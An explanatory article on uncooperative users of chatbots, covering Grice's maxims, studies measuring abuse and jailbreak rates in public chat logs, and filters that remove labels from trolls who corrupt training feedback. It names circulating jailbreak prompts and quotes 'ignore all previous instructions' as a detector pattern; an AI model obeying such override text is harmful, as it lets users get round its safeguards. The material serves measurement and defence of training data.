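# Uncooperative users of deployed dialogue systems: abuse, adversarial input and indifference

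## Why can a deployed dialogue system not assume cooperative users?

A dialogue system is software that converses with people in text or speech. The term covers rule-based chatbots on shop websites, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and assistants that run on large language models. Developers usually build one with a goal in mind for the conversation, such as booking an appointment or finishing an exercise, and usually test it with people who share that goal. An uncooperative user does not help reach that goal, because they are malicious, indifferent or there for something else.

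Sicilia, Healy and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Non-Cooperative Dialogue*, argue that every released system should expect uncooperative users, because nothing keeps them out. Even when the purpose of a conversation seems obvious, the user may be a bad actor who intends to damage, mislead or exploit the system, or an uninterested user who puts in little effort and does not care whether what they say is right. The paper's examples include Alexa, systems that help patients recover from injuries, and systems that teach a language. Sicilia and colleagues also warn that many systems keep learning from the conversations they collect, and that uncooperative users add harmful noise to this data, which can later produce unexpected behavior. The argument shows that uncooperative users can turn up but includes no estimate of how many do.

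### What cooperation means in a conversation

The standard account comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Talk is not normally a string of disconnected remarks, Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observed; the people in it recognize some common purpose, or at least a direction that they all accept. Grice's cooperative principle tells each speaker to contribute what that purpose requires at that point in the exchange. Four groups of maxims spell this out:

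- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true, which rules out both what you believe to be false and what you lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Suppose a rehabilitation program asks a man with a healing knee how many of his ten leg raises he finished. He did none, but types "all ten". The program then asks whether the knee hurts, and he replies that his team lost again last night. The lie breaks the maxim of quality but can't be detected from its wording, while the remark about his team obviously breaks the maxim of relation. The lie is probably more harmful, since the program may now set harder exercises.

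Grice also distinguished several ways of failing a maxim. A speaker may violate it quietly, which is liable to mislead, or opt out by making it clear that they will not cooperate. Two maxims may clash, as when a speaker cannot give enough information without guessing. Or the speaker may flout a maxim so blatantly that the listener looks for a hidden meaning. The man with the knee might be flouting one, since a human physiotherapist could well take "my team lost" to mean "please don't ask". An irrelevant answer is therefore weak evidence that a user is uncooperative.

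Grice did not use "cooperative" in its dictionary sense, as Davies (2000) points out. His theory is about the gap between what people say and what they mean, and its maxims are a poor test of good conduct. An abusive answer such as "Tuesday, you idiot" can be true, relevant and brief. Grice mentions "Be polite" only as one of several further maxims outside his four groups. Someone trying to get forbidden instructions from a chatbot may also write clear, relevant requests throughout. When these users are uncooperative, it is because of their relation to the goal of the conversation.

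For a time, Grice was attracted to the idea that people follow the conversational maxims because of a near-contract, like the one between two people mending a car. They share the immediate aim of fixing it, even if each plans to drive off and leave the other stranded. But quarrels and letters fit that picture badly, and Grice moved to a more tentative proposal that anyone who cares about the goals central to conversation, such as exchanging information or influencing others, has reason to follow the maxims. A deployed system cannot assume that its users have this reason, because some may not care whether a chatbot understands them. Grice also gave a duller explanation, that people cooperate out of habit and that telling the truth takes less effort than inventing lies. This probably keeps many indifferent users roughly honest in what they type, but it fails for ratings, where clicking any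 button takes less effort than reading the answer.

### Why people do not cooperate

Much of the evidence available outside chatbot companies about how people use chatbots comes from three public sources. One is the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The site uses the votes to rank models publicly. It had collected more than 82 million votes by mid-2026, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*.

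*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations that people held with 25 models on the Arena site and a related demo between April and August 2023. It keeps unsafe messages so that researchers can study them, but includes no votes.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations, and collected about a million between April 2023 and May 2024. A larger version of the dataset runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only the part before September 2024 because the later months contain huge spikes of activity that does not look like conversation.

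None of these sources records why people wrote what they wrote. The nearest thing to a classification comes from Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, who divide the public into engaged "helpers" and "trolls", and count both unengaged and malicious users as trolls. That is enough for cleaning data. For deciding how to respond to a person, a finer division by motive is more useful:

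- Malice. The user wants the system to fail, to say something offensive or to learn something false.
- Hostility or frustration. The user is angry at the machine, at the company behind it or at something else entirely. Many of these people presumably wanted the conversation to work, and it didn't.
- Curiosity about limits. The user wants to see what the system will do. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) describes the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models and tend to send adversarial and explicit prompts early on.
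- Indifference. The user has no quarrel with the system and no stake in the outcome.
- A conflicting goal. The user wants something from the system, but not what the operator built it for. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M that followed a single template, and suspected that scripts had submitted them in batches. Whoever ran those scripts may simply have wanted free output.

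A single message rarely shows why a user is being uncooperative. "You are useless" may come from someone whose request the system has misheard three times, someone checking whether the bot will insult them back, or someone who enjoys abusing it. Wrong ratings are just as ambiguous. Ju and colleagues model a "lazy troll", who adds random errors, separately from a troll who reverses labels on purpose, but a single wrong label could come from either.

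How often people reuse a jailbreak prompt, which is meant to trick a model into producing restricted output, can suggest why they use it. Zhao and colleagues counted these prompts in WildChat and found that many were exact copies of texts circulating online. "Do Anything Now" appeared 2,337 times from 531 users, or about four times each, while "Narotica" appeared 3,903 times from 211 users, or about 18 times each. Four attempts could easily be curiosity, but eighteen looks more like people who wanted the output (erotica, to judge by the name) and had found a way to get it. The inference is loose, since averages can hide a few very heavy users and the dataset identifies people only by their network addresses.

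### From one message to the next model

Companies often don't share their users' conversations, but *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes each step in how Meta handled them for the chatbot of the same name, which it opened to adults in the United States that year. A bored visitor might tell the bot about a black cat that does not exist, and later mark a correct reply as wrong.

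A safety classifier and a list of keywords check the visitor's message first. If either flags it, the bot changes the subject. The claim about the cat is false but harmless, so it passes. The model can then write a one-line summary, such as "I have a black cat", and store it in a long-term memory that later replies can use. The lie can therefore affect the conversation well before any training. Next the model decides whether to search the internet, writes a reply and runs it through the same safety checks.

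A user can give a chatbot false feedback through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. If the user clicks thumbs-down on a correct reply, a menu offers five reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, or other. The user can choose "nonsensical or incorrect". The bot then apologizes and may ask what it could have done better, which lets the user type a wrong correction as well.

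Unless the visitor has unticked a box, the conversation becomes available for research once Meta has removed identifying details. In training, the thumbs-down turns the correct reply into an example of what to avoid, and the typed correction can become an example of what to say. Where both sides of a conversation play similar roles, developers can train a model to imitate the human's messages. Researchers can also treat missing feedback as a label. The BlenderBot 3 logs that Ju and colleagues studied had no safety labels from users, so the researchers treated every message as if its author had marked it safe.

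Training then happens in large batches, not live. The delay gives the operator time to filter the data, but nobody sees the effect of a false rating until the next model appears, and by then it is mixed in with the effects of everything else. The version of BlenderBot 3 that Shuster and colleagues released had learned from the feedback of paid workers, and they planned to train later versions on feedback from the public.

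Uncooperative users can also affect the training of assistants that run on large language models. Zhao and colleagues describe three usual phases of development: training on a very large body of text, further training on example conversations, and optional tuning to human preferences. Both the example conversations and the preference ratings can come from the public. Bad data does not necessarily ruin the resulting model. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B, a small open model, on raw WildChat conversations and tested it on MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers. It averaged 6.35, against 6.13 for Vicuna, a comparable open model. But the replies in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even a rude user's conversation contained a capable model's answer. MT-bench also grades skills such as writing and coding rather than conduct towards a hostile user.

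### Who bears the damage

An uncooperative user can do damage in three places: in the conversation itself, in what the system learns, and in how people measure it.

The user is often the person most exposed to harm in the conversation. The man who lied about his leg raises gets the wrong exercises. The operator pays for the wasted computing, and its reputation may suffer if the system says something offensive. Users partly determine whether it does, because the meaning of a reply depends on the message it answers. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, give the example of "I agree with you!", which is harmless alone but becomes an endorsement when it follows a hateful statement. It remains unsettled whether such a system can have experiences, and therefore whether abuse can harm it too.

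When uncooperative users corrupt what a system learns, they mainly harm later users, who cannot know why the system treats them as it does. The operator must then clean the data or shut the system down, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay in 2016. Cleaning the data also harms some honest users, because a filter that discards unusual ratings will discard some of theirs.

Evaluation can go wrong both before and after release. Developers often score chatbots on how human or engaging they seem, but Dinan and colleagues object that none of the usual methods directly considers safety. A system can therefore do well with friendly testers and still fail with the first hostile user. After release, the problem lies in users' votes. Arena hides the models' names until a visitor has voted, which, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes, stops people from judging a model by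 its reputation, but they can still vote without reading the answers. Random votes pull the scores of good and bad models together, and votes with a consistent bias can move a model up or down the ranking. This hurts developers who misjudge their own models and customers who choose by the ranking. A good deal of money now depends on these judgments. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid service, which sells performance analytics drawn from its users, has reached an annualized revenue of $100 million.

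A careless vote may distort a ranking and, some months later, a model's training. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Arena, offered vote data to model providers who wanted to improve their models, and the site still shares conversations with providers.

### Paid annotators and the public

Developers could avoid much of this by learning only from people whom they pay and instruct. Ju and colleagues, for example, required their paid workers to pass a qualification test of five conversations. They then hid one conversation with a known answer among the real ones and discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong. Their need for this check suggests that pay alone does not ensure attention. Arena and WildChat had no comparable control over their visitors, who needed no account to take part.

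Messages from the public are flagged as toxic more often than messages written for a dataset. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier over user messages from several collections. It flagged 0.00% in Dolly, whose prompts experts wrote, and 0.53% in the crowdsourced Open Assistant, compared with 3.08% in a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat. Most of the flagged messages in WildChat were sexual, so the gap is better evidence of what people do without instructions than of hostility. Crowdworkers used a broader measure for one subset of the public's messages to BlenderBot 3 and judged 31% to be poor, meaning off topic, nonsensical, rude or bad in some other way.

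Still, there are good reasons to learn from the public. Paid work is expensive, and Shuster and colleagues argue that the instructions given to workers largely determine what the data contains, which may have little to do with what ordinary users want to talk about. A model trained only on such data may therefore be poorly prepared for those users.

Research on uncooperative users has the same difficulty, because much of it relies on cooperative people who misbehave on request. Sicilia and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour to deceive a program in a guessing game. Ju and colleagues built their main benchmark from clean crowdworker data and then corrupted the labels according to fixed rules. Half of that data was messages that workers had made difficult on request. Researchers using these designs know exactly who lied and when, which they can't learn from public logs. But the designs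 cover only the kinds of bad behavior that researchers thought to request.

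## How common are abuse and adversarial input?

Published estimates range from less than 1% of messages to more than half of users. Much of the gap comes from what researchers count. Someone who swears at a chatbot once a year adds almost nothing to the rate per message but still counts as an abusive user in the rate per user. Researchers must also decide whether asking a chatbot for a racist joke counts as abusing it. The most detailed data come from people trying out models in 2023, and there seem to be no comparable public figures for today's assistants.

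### Abuse of earlier chatbots

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), in *ConvAbuse*, studied what real users had written or said to three systems:

- ELIZA, a version of the 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist by asking open questions. Its conversations date from 2002 to 2007.
- Alana v2, a social chatbot with a female name and voice, which competed in an Amazon contest for Alexa chatbots. Its conversations date from 2017 and 2018.
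- CarbonBot, an assistant on Facebook Messenger that tried to persuade people to buy carbon offsets for their flights. Its conversations date from 2019 and 2020.

Eight gender studies students rated the messages on a scale from +1 to −3. Non-abusive messages got +1, ambiguous ones 0, rude ones that still left room for conversation −1, aggressive insults −2, and attacks that incited hatred or violence −3. The students also recorded the target of any abuse, its type and whether it was explicit. At least three students rated each message, and they could see the preceding turns.

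The share of ratings between −1 and −3 was 27.2% for Alana v2, 21.2% for ELIZA and 6.7% for CarbonBot. Cercas Curry and colleagues used lists of profanities and hate terms to find Alana v2 and ELIZA conversations that were likely to contain abuse, so those two figures are not base rates. They rated all of CarbonBot's messages, so 6.7% describes its real traffic, though a bot that tries to sell carbon offsets may annoy people more than most bots do.

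The corpus is more useful for showing what the abuse was like. The abuse targeted the system 92% of the time, whereas only 47% of the abusive posts in a Twitter dataset were in the second person. Sexual harassment was the most common type, at about 40%, followed by sexism at 19% and attacks on the system's intelligence at 12%. Alana v2 drew significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than the other systems. ELIZA also has a female-sounding name, so Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that a name alone may not be enough to provoke such abuse. But Alana v2 and ELIZA also differed in purpose and decade, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a female voice.

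Even trained raters often disagreed. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the students scored 0.69 on whether a message was abusive, 0.46 on how severe it was and only 0.26 on whether the abuse was explicit. Some read "wtf" as explicit abuse and others as ordinary frustration. This disagreement is also a problem for any automatic detector, since its developers need human judgments to check it against.

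### Two detectors that flag different messages

The largest study of the question is *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems*, which Zeng, Hasan and He published in September 2026. They examined the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the Arena dataset, which contain about 1.5 million user messages. They ran two detectors over every user message.

One was a lexicon, a list of text patterns in eight categories: profanity, insults, threats, jailbreaks, pressure for sexual content, demanding speech, identity hate and false claims of authority. Most of the patterns target language addressed to the assistant, such as "you are useless" or "ignore all previous instructions". In long messages, matches generally count only near the beginning or the end, to reduce false alarms from pasted text.

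The other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, whose labels come with the dataset. It estimates whether a message contains harassment, hate, sexual material, violence or self-harm, but not whom the message is aimed at. A request for a racist story can therefore trigger it even if the user is civil to the model. The classifier usually doesn't flag "Ignore all previous instructions", because the message contains nothing toxic.

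Zeng and colleagues compared the lexicon with the classifier's harassment and hate labels. The lexicon flagged 31,755 turns and the classifier 16,484, but only 3,240 turns were in both groups. The two detectors still gave the same verdict on 97.21% of turns, because each leaves nearly everything unflagged. Two detectors that flagged turns at random, at the same rates, would agree on 96.83%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the gain over chance by the largest gain possible:

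kappa = (97.21 − 96.83) / (100 − 96.83) ≈ 0.12

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.12 is very weak. The two detectors mostly measure different things, so this doesn't mean that either is broken. A company that relied on the moderation classifier alone would miss most jailbreaks.

### From 4.96% to 0.90%

If every moderation label counts, 4.96% of user turns triggered at least one detector. But most of the classifier's labels were for sexual content, and someone who asks a chatbot for erotica is not necessarily mistreating it. Zeng and colleagues therefore also calculated a narrower figure using only the lexicon and the harassment and hate labels, which was 44,999 turns, or 3.00%.

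Many of those are false alarms. To find out how many, Zeng and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge samples of the flagged turns. Precision is the share of flagged turns that really are what the detector was looking for. It was 82.4% for jailbreaks but only 11.5% for profanity, since people also swear in fiction, in quotations and about third parties. The patterns for demanding speech did little better, at 16.5%, partly because they matched harmless instructions to answer "yes or no". Multiplying each group of turns by its precision gives the corrected estimate:

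| Flagged by | Turns | Precision | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both detectors | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Harassment and hate labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

Dividing 13,470 by the 1,498,473 user turns gives 0.90%. Zeng and colleagues put the 95% interval at 0.82% to 0.99%.

Precision was lower for turns that both detectors flagged than for turns that only the lexicon flagged, because the judge applied different tests to the two groups. For the lexicon-only turns, a real jailbreak or a real demand for explicit content counted as correct. Turns that both detectors flagged counted only if the content was aimed at the assistant itself, and much of the content in those turns was erotica or role-play full of swearing.

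Most of the 0.90% is jailbreaks and pressure for sexual content, which after correction account for about 0.35% and 0.32% of turns. Profanity, insults and threats account for only about 0.13%, plus perhaps 0.07% that only the moderation classifier caught, so roughly one message in 500 was abuse in the everyday sense. Copying also inflates the jailbreak figure, as the lexicon flagged 6,403 jailbreak messages but only 2,199 distinct texts.

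The correction depends heavily on one language model's judgments. One of the three researchers rechecked 107 items without seeing the model's judgments and agreed with them 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. But profanity was the only lexicon category in this check, so nobody has confirmed the model's judgments on jailbreaks and sexual content, which contribute most to the total.

Recall, the share of real cases that a detector finds, is a bigger problem. It can't be estimated from flagged messages alone, so Zeng and colleagues read 29 turns that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four (13.8%, 95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%). If that rate held across the corpus, the detectors would have missed mistreatment in about 13% of all turns, more than ten times as much as they found. It probably doesn't hold, because the 29 turns came from a few neighboring parts of the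 data. All four missed cases were attempts to extract content or push the model into a role-play, not insults or threats. The detectors may well miss many manipulative prompts and few insults, but 29 turns are far too few to tell.

### Which models attract hostile users

Hostility varied greatly between models. Zeng and colleagues compared the 24 models with at least 2,000 English conversations. The share of conversations with at least one harassment or hate label from the classifier ranged from 0.54% for claude-1 to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. One possible explanation for this 13-fold difference is that bad models make people angry.

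Zeng and colleagues found that, relative to the average, the rate of hostility varied more than twice as much between models in first messages, which users write before the model has answered, as in later ones. The rate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% in first messages and from 0.34% to 2.26% in messages that followed an answer. This suggests that bad answers did not cause most of the hostility, because their effect should appear only after the first message. Part of the variation in first messages came from people pasting the same openings repeatedly, but a 15-fold range remained after Zeng and colleagues removed the duplicates.

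So most of the spread comes from which users each model attracts. Users who want offensive text presumably look for models with few restrictions. The data do not show exactly how this sorting happened, because they mix Arena's blind comparisons, where visitors could not choose a model, with chats where they could. The same person may also have written differently to different models.

The labels behind this comparison mostly capture requests for toxic text. Based on the precision figures in the table, only about 2,200 of the 16,484 turns labelled as harassment or hate were aimed at the assistant. Unsurprisingly, requests for toxic text depend on a model's reputation. Plain insults may depend on it less, but the comparison provides little evidence about them.

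A system's own conduct can still affect how often users are hostile. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk to people who had posted toxic comments online, to encourage them to reflect. Participants were hostile in 29% of conversations in the first wave and 11% in the second, when the chatbots took a different approach. The two waves may have reached somewhat different people, so the new approach may not explain the whole drop. Both rates are much higher than Arena's, which is expected because participants were recruited for their toxic comments.

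### When users turn hostile

The timing suggests that jailbreaks and insults have different causes. Jailbreaks and other attempts to pressure the model appeared in 1.14% of first turns, 0.53% of second turns and 0.74% of twelfth turns. Many users evidently arrived with a prepared prompt, tried it, and then stopped trying or left. Profanity, insults and threats rose from 0.84% of first turns to 1.25% of twelfth turns, which looks more like growing frustration.

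Zeng and colleagues also found a rise when they followed only conversations with at least twelve user turns, from 0.53% at the second turn to 1.25% at the twelfth, so the increase is not due only to rude people having longer conversations. However, these are raw lexicon rates, and most of the matches are profanity, where the lexicon was usually wrong. Role-plays that become cruder could account for some of the rise.

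### Apologies and hostility

Users were more likely to be hostile after the model had apologized. Among 721,020 pairs of a model's reply and the user's next message, the lexicon flagged 3.16% of messages after an apology as hostile, compared with 1.66% of messages after other replies.

Zeng and colleagues then adjusted for other features of the conversation, such as its length and whether the model had refused a request. The odds of hostility after an apology were still 1.56 times as high when measured with the lexicon, and 2.19 times as high when measured with the moderation classifier. The association appeared in 20 of the 23 models with enough data.

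Across 24 models, however, those that apologized more often tended to receive less hostility after their answers (a correlation of −0.47). Both findings can be true, because a well-trained model may apologize readily and have mostly calm users, even though each of its apologies comes when something has gone wrong.

Neither finding isolates the effect of apologies. Within a conversation, a model often apologizes because it has made a mistake or the user has complained, and either could itself lead to the next insult. Hostile users also tend to stay hostile. When Zeng and colleagues controlled for whether the user's previous message was hostile, the odds ratios fell to 1.25 and 1.64. They had no measure of whether the model's answer was wrong, which is probably the most important control.

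They suspect that models learn to offer an apology in place of a solution. In a small sample, 57% of genuine apologies came with a refusal or no real answer. This is consistent with their suspicion, but also with the simpler explanation that people get angry when they don't get help. An experiment that removed apologies at random from otherwise identical replies could distinguish between these explanations.

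The comparison across models is weaker still, because it uses 24 data points. Companies that train a model to apologize politely usually train it to be more useful too, and such models may attract different people. The correlation therefore doesn't show that adding apologies to a model would make its users kinder.

### Companion chatbots

People use companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI as friends or romantic partners, so abuse might look different there. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 30,000 screenshots of such conversations that users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's moderation system gave 26.78% of them a high score for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm.

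This is a poor guide to how often people abuse their companions. Users choose which screenshots to post, and Chu and colleagues warn that the sample contains too many sensational exchanges. Forum users also reward such posts. When a chatbot produced something harmful, jokes and mock praise were the most common theme in the replies. In addition, the moderation system cannot reliably separate abuse from play. For example, it counted a message as violent because the user claimed to have murdered the chatbot's entire family.

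Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but their counts support this only weakly. They recorded the turn at which each side first crossed the threshold for harassment. More users than chatbots first crossed it at the first turn (827 cases to 679), but more chatbots did so at the second (780 to 529), third and fourth. People also tend to post short excerpts, so the first turn in a screenshot is often not the first turn of the conversation, and the user may have been responding to something earlier.

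### Figures for current assistants

None of these rates can serve as a base rate for today's assistants. Arena's visitors in 2023 came to test models, so adversarial input was probably much more common there than in ordinary use. Insults could be either more or less common. They might be less common because people comparing two chatbots for fun have less reason to get angry than someone whose assistant has just ruined an afternoon's work. The BlenderBot 3 deployment doesn't provide a base rate for abuse either, because not all of its 31% of poor messages were abusive.

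The closest thing to recent deployment data comes from a company called Searchable, which analyzed 8 million messages to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from September 2025 to September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026). NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that a third of American users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot during the year, but only 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory.

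These two numbers conflict less than they seem to, because a very low rate of insults per message can produce a high rate per user. If every message had a one in a thousand chance of containing an insult, a third of users would have insulted the chatbot at least once after 400 messages each (1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 0.33). Real users differ from one another, so this calculation is only an illustration. The word count may also overstate abuse, since most profanity in the Arena data was not aimed at the assistant.

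葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, reports that in Searchable's data, 52% of hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misunderstanding, while 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. If this is right, most abuse of current assistants comes from people who wanted the conversation to work.

The chatbots fixed the problem in 24% of cases where the user was insulting and 35% where the user was not. 24 Канал presents this as proof that rudeness makes the answers worse. But people probably swear more when a problem is hard or the chatbot has already failed several times, and those problems are less likely to get fixed anyway.

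Survey results vary widely, partly because the questions differ. In a survey by Bitkom, a German industry association, 6% of 1,005 respondents said they had insulted an AI bot, according to heise online's *Men insult AI bots*. Talker Research asked 2,000 Americans to choose the best description of their manner towards AI and automated services, and 7% chose "sometimes impolite". Someone who is usually polite but has sworn at a chatbot once would probably have chosen a different answer. By contrast, a survey by the chatbot vendor Tidio found that most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once, according to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*.

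Sustained abuse is probably much rarer than any of this suggests. Anthropic lets its model Claude end a conversation as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed. It describes such situations as "extreme edge cases" that the vast majority of users will never notice. A third of users could still have sworn at a chatbot at some point if very few of them continued the abuse.

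## What noise do such users add to training data, and can it be filtered out?

Uncooperative users produce wrong labels in clusters, because someone who gives one bad label often gives more. This makes their noise easier to find than random mistakes, provided the developer knows which labels came from the same person. In simulations, the best filter that used this information cut a classifier's error rate from 31% to 12%, but the gain was much smaller on real feedback from the public.

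Suppose 20 people each label ten messages as safe or unsafe, and 40% of the 200 labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, most people get about four wrong and nobody stands out. If instead ten people get eight wrong each and the others get none wrong, a developer who identifies those ten people has found the source of every wrong label. Ordinary training can't use this pattern, because it ignores who gave each label.

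Mislabeling by users is harder to correct when it is consistent than when it is random. If people mislabel messages at random less than half the time, most labels for any kind of message will still be right, so collecting more data helps. But if everyone who sends a certain kind of insult marks it as safe, most labels for that kind of insult will be wrong, and more data from the same people will reinforce the mistake.

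### The SafetyMix benchmark

Ju and colleagues built the SafetyMix benchmark by assigning clean crowdworker data to simulated users and corrupting the labels. The task is to train a classifier that distinguishes safe messages from unsafe ones. The pool holds 30,000 messages, 10% of them unsafe. Half are ordinary and half are adversarial (deliberately difficult). An adversarial unsafe message might contain no rude words and be offensive only because of what it implies.

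Each training set contains only 200 messages, about ten per user, plus another 24 for deciding when to stop training and which settings to use (validation). Ju and colleagues kept the sets small because the task would otherwise have been too easy. In the main experiments, half the users are helpers and half are trolls of a single type. The trained classifier is tested on 1,000 correctly labeled messages, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. Its score is the average of its accuracy on the two classes, so labeling every message safe would score 50% rather than 90%.

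A transition matrix describes how each type of user labels messages. It gives the probability of each label for each true class. This is the matrix for a standard troll, who flips 80% of labels:

| | Message is safe | Message is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| User labels it safe | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| User labels it unsafe | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A helper's matrix has 1 where the label matches the truth and 0 elsewhere. The next table shows the two kinds of mistake for each type and the classifier's error rate after ordinary training.

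| User type | Messages they send | Safe messages labeled unsafe | Unsafe messages labeled safe | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Standard troll | Ordinary | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| Master troll | Adversarial | 80% | 80% | 29% |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Safe troll | Both kinds | 0% | 100% | 21% |
| Unsafe troll | Both kinds | 100% | 0% | 22% |
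| Gaslight troll | Adversarial, all unsafe | (sends none) | 100% | 21% |

Standard trolls are half the users and flip 80% of their labels, so 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all labels are wrong. If the trolls are lazy instead, they choose 80% of their labels at random and half of those are right by luck, so only 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20% of all labels are wrong. The classifier's error rate is also about half as high, at 16% with lazy trolls compared with 31% with standard trolls. When half of all labels are wrong, they carry no information about the truth, and Ju and colleagues found that the classifier then did no better than chance.

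### How the filters work

All the filters that Ju and colleagues built start with cross-validation:

1. Split the training data into several parts.
2. Set one part aside and train a model on the others.
3. Use that model to predict the labels in the part set aside.
4. Repeat until every message has a prediction.

Each prediction therefore comes from a model that never saw the label in question. This matters because a model that has trained on a wrong label may simply reproduce it. The filters differ in what they do when the prediction and the user's label conflict:

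- Per-example removal deletes every label that conflicts with its prediction. A variant flips the label instead.
- Per-user removal works out what share of a user's labels conflict with the predictions. If the share is above a threshold, it deletes everything from that user.
- Per-user+example removal deletes the worst users in the same way, and then deletes the conflicting labels of everyone else.
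- Soft PURR (per-user robust removal) makes a separate decision about each label, but takes the user's other labels into account.

The developer then trains a model on the cleaned data, uses it to clean the validation data, and trains the final classifier on what is left.

Soft PURR gives each label x a trust score:

score(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · g

Here f(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over the user's other labels. The weight α is between 0 and 1.

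Suppose a user marks a message as safe, but the model puts the probability that it is unsafe at 60%. Then f(x) is 0.4, and the label is doubtful. With α = 0.5, the result depends on who gave it:

- For a trusted user, whose other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65.
- For a distrusted user, whose other labels average 0.3, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35.

Deleting every label that scores below 0.5 removes the distrusted user's label but keeps the trusted user's. Per-example removal would delete both.

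At α = 1 the user's record drops out of the formula, and soft PURR becomes per-example removal. Ju and colleagues write that this happens at α = 0, but that doesn't match their formula. The remark may be left over from the version Shuster and colleagues describe, in which α multiplies the scores of the user's other labels, so that α = 0 removes their effect.

### What the filters achieved

| Filter | Helpers only | Standard trolls | Lazy trolls | Safe trolls | Gaslight trolls |
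|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Per-user+example removal | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, per-user+example removal reduced the error rate from 31% to 12%. Removing all the wrong labels and no others would have reduced it to 8%, but not back to 4%, because the classifier would have had 40% less data.

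Filters that combine the user's record with the individual label support Ju and colleagues' conclusion that user-based filters work best. Per-user removal alone does not, as it did worse than per-example removal against standard trolls. It also discards the 20% of labels that standard trolls get right. Against lazy trolls, the user's record added nothing, as the best user-based filter only matched per-example removal at 8%. Lazy trolls label 60% of their messages correctly, so their records look more like those of helpers. Differences of a point or two mean little, since each figure is an average over five or ten runs with tiny training sets.

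The filters also discarded many correct labels. Per-user+example removal caught 83% of the standard trolls' wrong labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were wrong. In a set of 200 labels with 80 wrong ones, this means deleting about 123 labels, 57 of them correct. About 14 of the remaining 77 would be wrong, so the share of wrong labels falls from 40% to 18%. Soft PURR caught 95% of the wrong labels, but by the same arithmetic it left only about 54 labels. That is probably why its error rate was higher, at 15%, even though its data was cleaner. Such losses would matter less to a service with millions of ratings.

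All four filters made things worse when the trolls were gaslighters, who send only subtle unsafe messages and mark them all as safe. The helpers in this experiment send only ordinary messages, so the models used for cross-validation learn partly from the trolls' labels and never see a subtle unsafe message labeled correctly. Per-example removal caught only 12% of the wrong labels, and 71% of the examples it deleted were correctly labeled.

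Per-user removal's poor result is harder to explain. It deleted 63% of the gaslighters' labels and no correct ones, yet the error rate rose from 21% to 38%. One possible reason is that the developer chose the settings using 24 validation messages that also contained labels from trolls. Ju and colleagues also tried soft bootstrapping, an older method that deletes nothing and trains on a blend of the user's label and the model's own prediction. It left the error rate at 21%.

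The wrong labels that gaslighting produces can also arise without a deliberate strategy. Ju and colleagues treated every message in the BlenderBot 3 logs as marked safe, so all the abusive ones were mislabeled.

### Real conversations with BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues tested their filters on 527 messages from these logs, which people had sent to the chatbot in 81 conversations. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response. In the wider sample, crowdworkers had judged 31% of messages poor, and 42% of those were rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all messages.

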